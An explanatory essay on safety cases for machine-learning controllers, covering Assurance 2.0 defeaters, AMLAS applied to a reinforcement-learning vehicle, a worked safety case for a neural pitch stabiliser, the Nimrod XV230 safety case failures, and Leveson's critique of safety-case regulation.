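Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, limits safety case authors to five kinds of building block, to prevent common errors of reasoning (*Assurance 2.0*, 2020). It also requires them to search systematically for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. They can show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system to reduce the problem, or record it as a residual doubt that somebody must accept before the system goes into use. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*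 (2025), the case fails if a significant doubt remains that nobody can eliminate or mitigate. The framework sets no threshold for "significant", so practitioners have to propose one.

Some engineers count the defeaters they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 4|5 means four of five are resolved. The count does not show how serious the unresolved defeater is.

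The University of York's AMLAS guidance deals specifically with machine learning. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the learned component, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a section of the argument. York wrote AMLAS for supervised learning. Reinforcement learning has no finished dataset to check beforehand, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers are not allowed to see it.

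### AMLAS applied to a learned controller

Imrie and colleagues tested their version on a simulated delivery vehicle. A neural network took 48 range measurements as input and set the speeds of the left and right wheels. The vehicle had to reach its destination, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones.

| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 random trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
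|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the destination in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The developers thought the vehicle was ready, but it failed two of the three requirements when the verifiers started it 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage and revising the plans.

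The 57.6 per cent result is by itself only weak evidence of a true success rate below 60 per cent, because a vehicle that met that rate would do this badly in about a quarter of such tests. The time spent in unsafe zones is more worrying. The limit of 20 timesteps applies to every mission, so an average of 15.5 does not show that the vehicle met it even in the random trials, since many individual missions could have exceeded it.

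The verifiers also checked a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. The printed formal properties swap the codes for reaching the destination and hitting the obstacle, so they would require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The results suggest that this is a misprint, but if the engineers had entered the properties that way, the software would have checked the wrong requirement without reporting an error.

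Unlike an unstable aircraft, this vehicle can stop safely. Other applications are less like stabilisation. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier work that set out a full certification argument in GSN for a collision-avoidance Safety Net. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses safety-case templates for a network that detects objects during automated parking.

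### A worked case

This section uses the example of a hypothetical uncrewed research aircraft that is unstable in pitch. A small neural network stabilises it, and a monitor can switch to a conventional control law. The safety case's top claim is that failures of pitch stabilisation destroy the aircraft less than once in 1,000 flight hours. This rate would be unacceptable for an airliner, but the research aircraft carries nobody and its operator keeps people out of the area below.

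The claim applies only when the aircraft flies by day over a closed range, at 40 to 70 metres per second and below 1,500 metres. Its centre of gravity must also stay between two marked points, turbulence must be no worse than moderate, and the network must not change between flights.

Engineers can divide the permitted losses between the parts of the system. They allow one loss in 2,000 hours for faults in the sensors, actuators and power supply, and the same rate for failures of the network. The network stays within its share if it loses control at most once in 100 hours and the backup fails to recover the aircraft at most one time in 20.

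The subclaim about the recoverable region is that the aircraft's instability never exceeds 3.5 per second under the stated conditions. Engineers would measure the instability in a wind tunnel, then in flight, starting with ballast in the nose and moving the centre of gravity back in small steps. In the one-variable model, an aircraft with an instability of 3.5 per second can recover from 0.08 seconds of the worst wrong command if it starts within 51 per cent of the limit L. The monitor therefore starts the switch at 50 per cent, and would have to start it earlier if the actuator were slow.

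The strongest doubt is that the instability could be worse than measured, since Lockheed's engineers misjudged the F-117's yaw stability. If the instability were 4.5, the aircraft could survive the same wrong command only from 31 per cent of the assumed limit, and the monitor would act too late.

For sensing, engineers claim that the network, monitor and backup receive correct readings or detect a fault in time. The backup has its own gyros. Before each flight, a technician tilts the aircraft to check for wiring errors like the one on the F-117. Engineers also interrupt the sensors' power in the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues recommend that components report when their outputs are unknown or degraded, which helps with faults the designers anticipated. The main doubt is about a common cause of failure that nobody anticipated, such as the moisture in the B-2's sensors.

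The subclaim about controller behaviour is that the network lets the aircraft reach the monitor's threshold at most once in 100 hours. By the rule of three, 300 flight hours without such an event would support this. Engineers would also calculate stability margins and prove that the network obeys written rules. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) gives examples of such rules for a small network that steers a gliding drone. One requires the network to pitch the drone down whenever it is far above its intended path, and another limits how sharply the network's output may change. The drone imitates a seed that glides stably, so the example shows how to write such rules but not which ones an unstable aircraft would need. The strongest doubt about the subclaim is that the 300 hours may include too little of the weather in which the network would fail.

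Engineers would claim that the backup takes control within 0.08 seconds of the monitor's threshold being crossed, and that it recovers the aircraft at least 19 times in 20. They would support the first figure by analysing the longest possible switching time, and the second by injecting wrong commands on 60 test flights. If the aircraft survived all 60, the rule of three would support the 19-in-20 figure with about 95% confidence. Singletary and colleagues also deliberately provoked a safety system in flight, although their filter did not stabilise the aircraft. The greatest doubt is whether injected faults resemble real ones, because the network may fail in the same gusts that the backup handles badly.

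The final subclaim is that the aircraft on the runway matches the one in the safety case. Before take-off, a computer compares the network's stored numbers with the approved version. Technicians record every repair and repeat the tilt test after any rewiring. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method called ReASSURE, which identifies the parts of a case that an update affects so that engineers know which evidence to renew. But retraining can affect nearly all the evidence about the network's behaviour, so a new version might need another 300 hours.

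Assurance 2.0 would require a decision about each doubt. Measurements in flight can settle the doubt about instability, and flying more of the 300 hours in moderate turbulence reduces the doubt about weather. Nobody can test for an unimagined sensor fault, so whoever approves the flights must accept that doubt or refuse permission. The statistics also leave some doubt, because the flight hours and the injected faults each support their figure with 95 per cent confidence, and confidence that both figures are correct could be as low as 90 per cent.

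### Removing the conventional backup

Suppose the operator removes the conventional control law to save weight and changes nothing else. If the network still loses control once in 100 hours, the operator would expect to lose an aircraft about every 95 hours, more than ten times as often as the top claim allows.

| Subclaim | What happens to its support |
|---|---|
| Recoverable region | The measurements still hold, but they no longer show that any controller can recover the aircraft from the monitor's threshold |
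| Sensing | The ground tests still count, but the backup's separate gyros are gone |
| Controller behaviour | The network may now fail only once in 2,000 hours, so the flight evidence needed rises from 300 hours to 6,000 |
| Backup | All support is lost |
| Maintenance and updates | The checks still work, but a faulty update can now destroy the aircraft directly |

A second neural network would be a poor replacement for the conventional law unless it failed in different conditions from the first. At the correlation of 0.26 measured between language models from different families, two networks that each failed once in 100 hours would fail together about once in 370 hours. With the allowance for other faults, the operator would lose an aircraft about every 310 hours. The correlation could be different for flight controllers, but the second network would have to catch 19 in 20 of the first network's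 failures to match the conventional law.

A proof could restore more of the lost support. If engineers proved that the network kept the aircraft within the recoverable region for every instability up to 3.5, they would no longer need 6,000 hours of flying to support the claim about its behaviour. But they would depend more on the measurement of 3.5 and on the sensors, because no other controller could take over if either was wrong.

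### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a fire destroyed the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, probably after overflowing during air-to-air refuelling. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had been finished the year before the fire and had missed the danger.

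According to the Military Aviation Authority's summary, every organisation involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. The safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system in a compartment that had neither. It stated that the hot pipe was used only while the engines started, although crews used it throughout flights. It gave the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling as one in a million flying hours, but 30 such leaks had occurred in 1988 alone. When the safety case was finished, 40 per cent of the hazards remained open.

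The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were evidence of safety, but they did not justify the conclusion that it was still safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, explains that the aircraft had aged and its operations had intensified. Engineers would make the same mistake with the learned stabiliser if they treated its first 300 hours as proof of safety after the weather, the loading or the network had changed.

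Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and giving maintainers and operators a major role in writing them. He also warned that GSN can be self-fulfilling, because authors begin with the goal of showing that the system is safe. Hawkins answers this by treating each claim as a proposal. After every level of the argument, the authors must look for reasons why its claims might be false. This would help only if they were free to report a problem and delay the project.

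### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 software experiment with John Knight, argued against this kind of regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons that it is. Leveson adds that reviewers have the same bias. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

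She also doubts that regulators can judge every kind of argument a company might offer. Norway had about 100 highly trained staff overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She prefers detailed rules drawn from experience, as in civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme.

Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases rigorously because they recognise the risk of bias. Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore regime, so he is well informed but not neutral. He argues that detailed rules suit submarines because one organisation operates a few similar classes, whereas oil platforms vary widely. His reply depends on a capable regulator, which Leveson doubts the United States could afford.

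Detailed rules have to be based on experience with similar systems, and there is almost none with neural networks that stabilise unstable aircraft, so developers have to argue from first principles. That lack of experience also makes it harder for regulators to spot a bad argument. A sensible compromise would be to keep fixed requirements for familiar parts, such as wiring and power supplies, and to have an independent team look for flaws in the argument about the network.

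### Whether safety cases improve safety

Accident rates cannot easily settle the dispute. Leveson wrote in 2011 that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her. Industries also tend to adopt safety cases after disasters, so a high accident rate may be the reason they use safety cases, not the result. Leveson later called it "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to their methods of regulation.

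The most direct evidence is about how organisations behave. A 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had made companies better at identifying and controlling hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views were mixed on whether the rules improved safety culture, and some companies questioned the cost. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and concluded that healthcare might do better to use safety cases to explain risks than to demonstrate acceptable safety to a regulator.

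In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, York researchers who work on safety cases, call the evidence for the method's value "poor". They found little systematic research, and note that the main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews. They explain that few safety cases are public and that no company will develop the same system twice to compare methods. Most other safety activities, including the alternatives to safety cases, have the same lack of evidence.

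Andrew Rae, another York researcher, replied to Leveson by suggesting smaller experiments to test which mistakes reviewers notice and whether they notice fewer after hearing that a system is probably safe. Researchers could give reviewers copies of the learned stabiliser's safety case with planted mistakes, such as backup gyros that share a power supply with the main ones, and tell only half the reviewers that the aircraft had already flown 300 hours without a failure.
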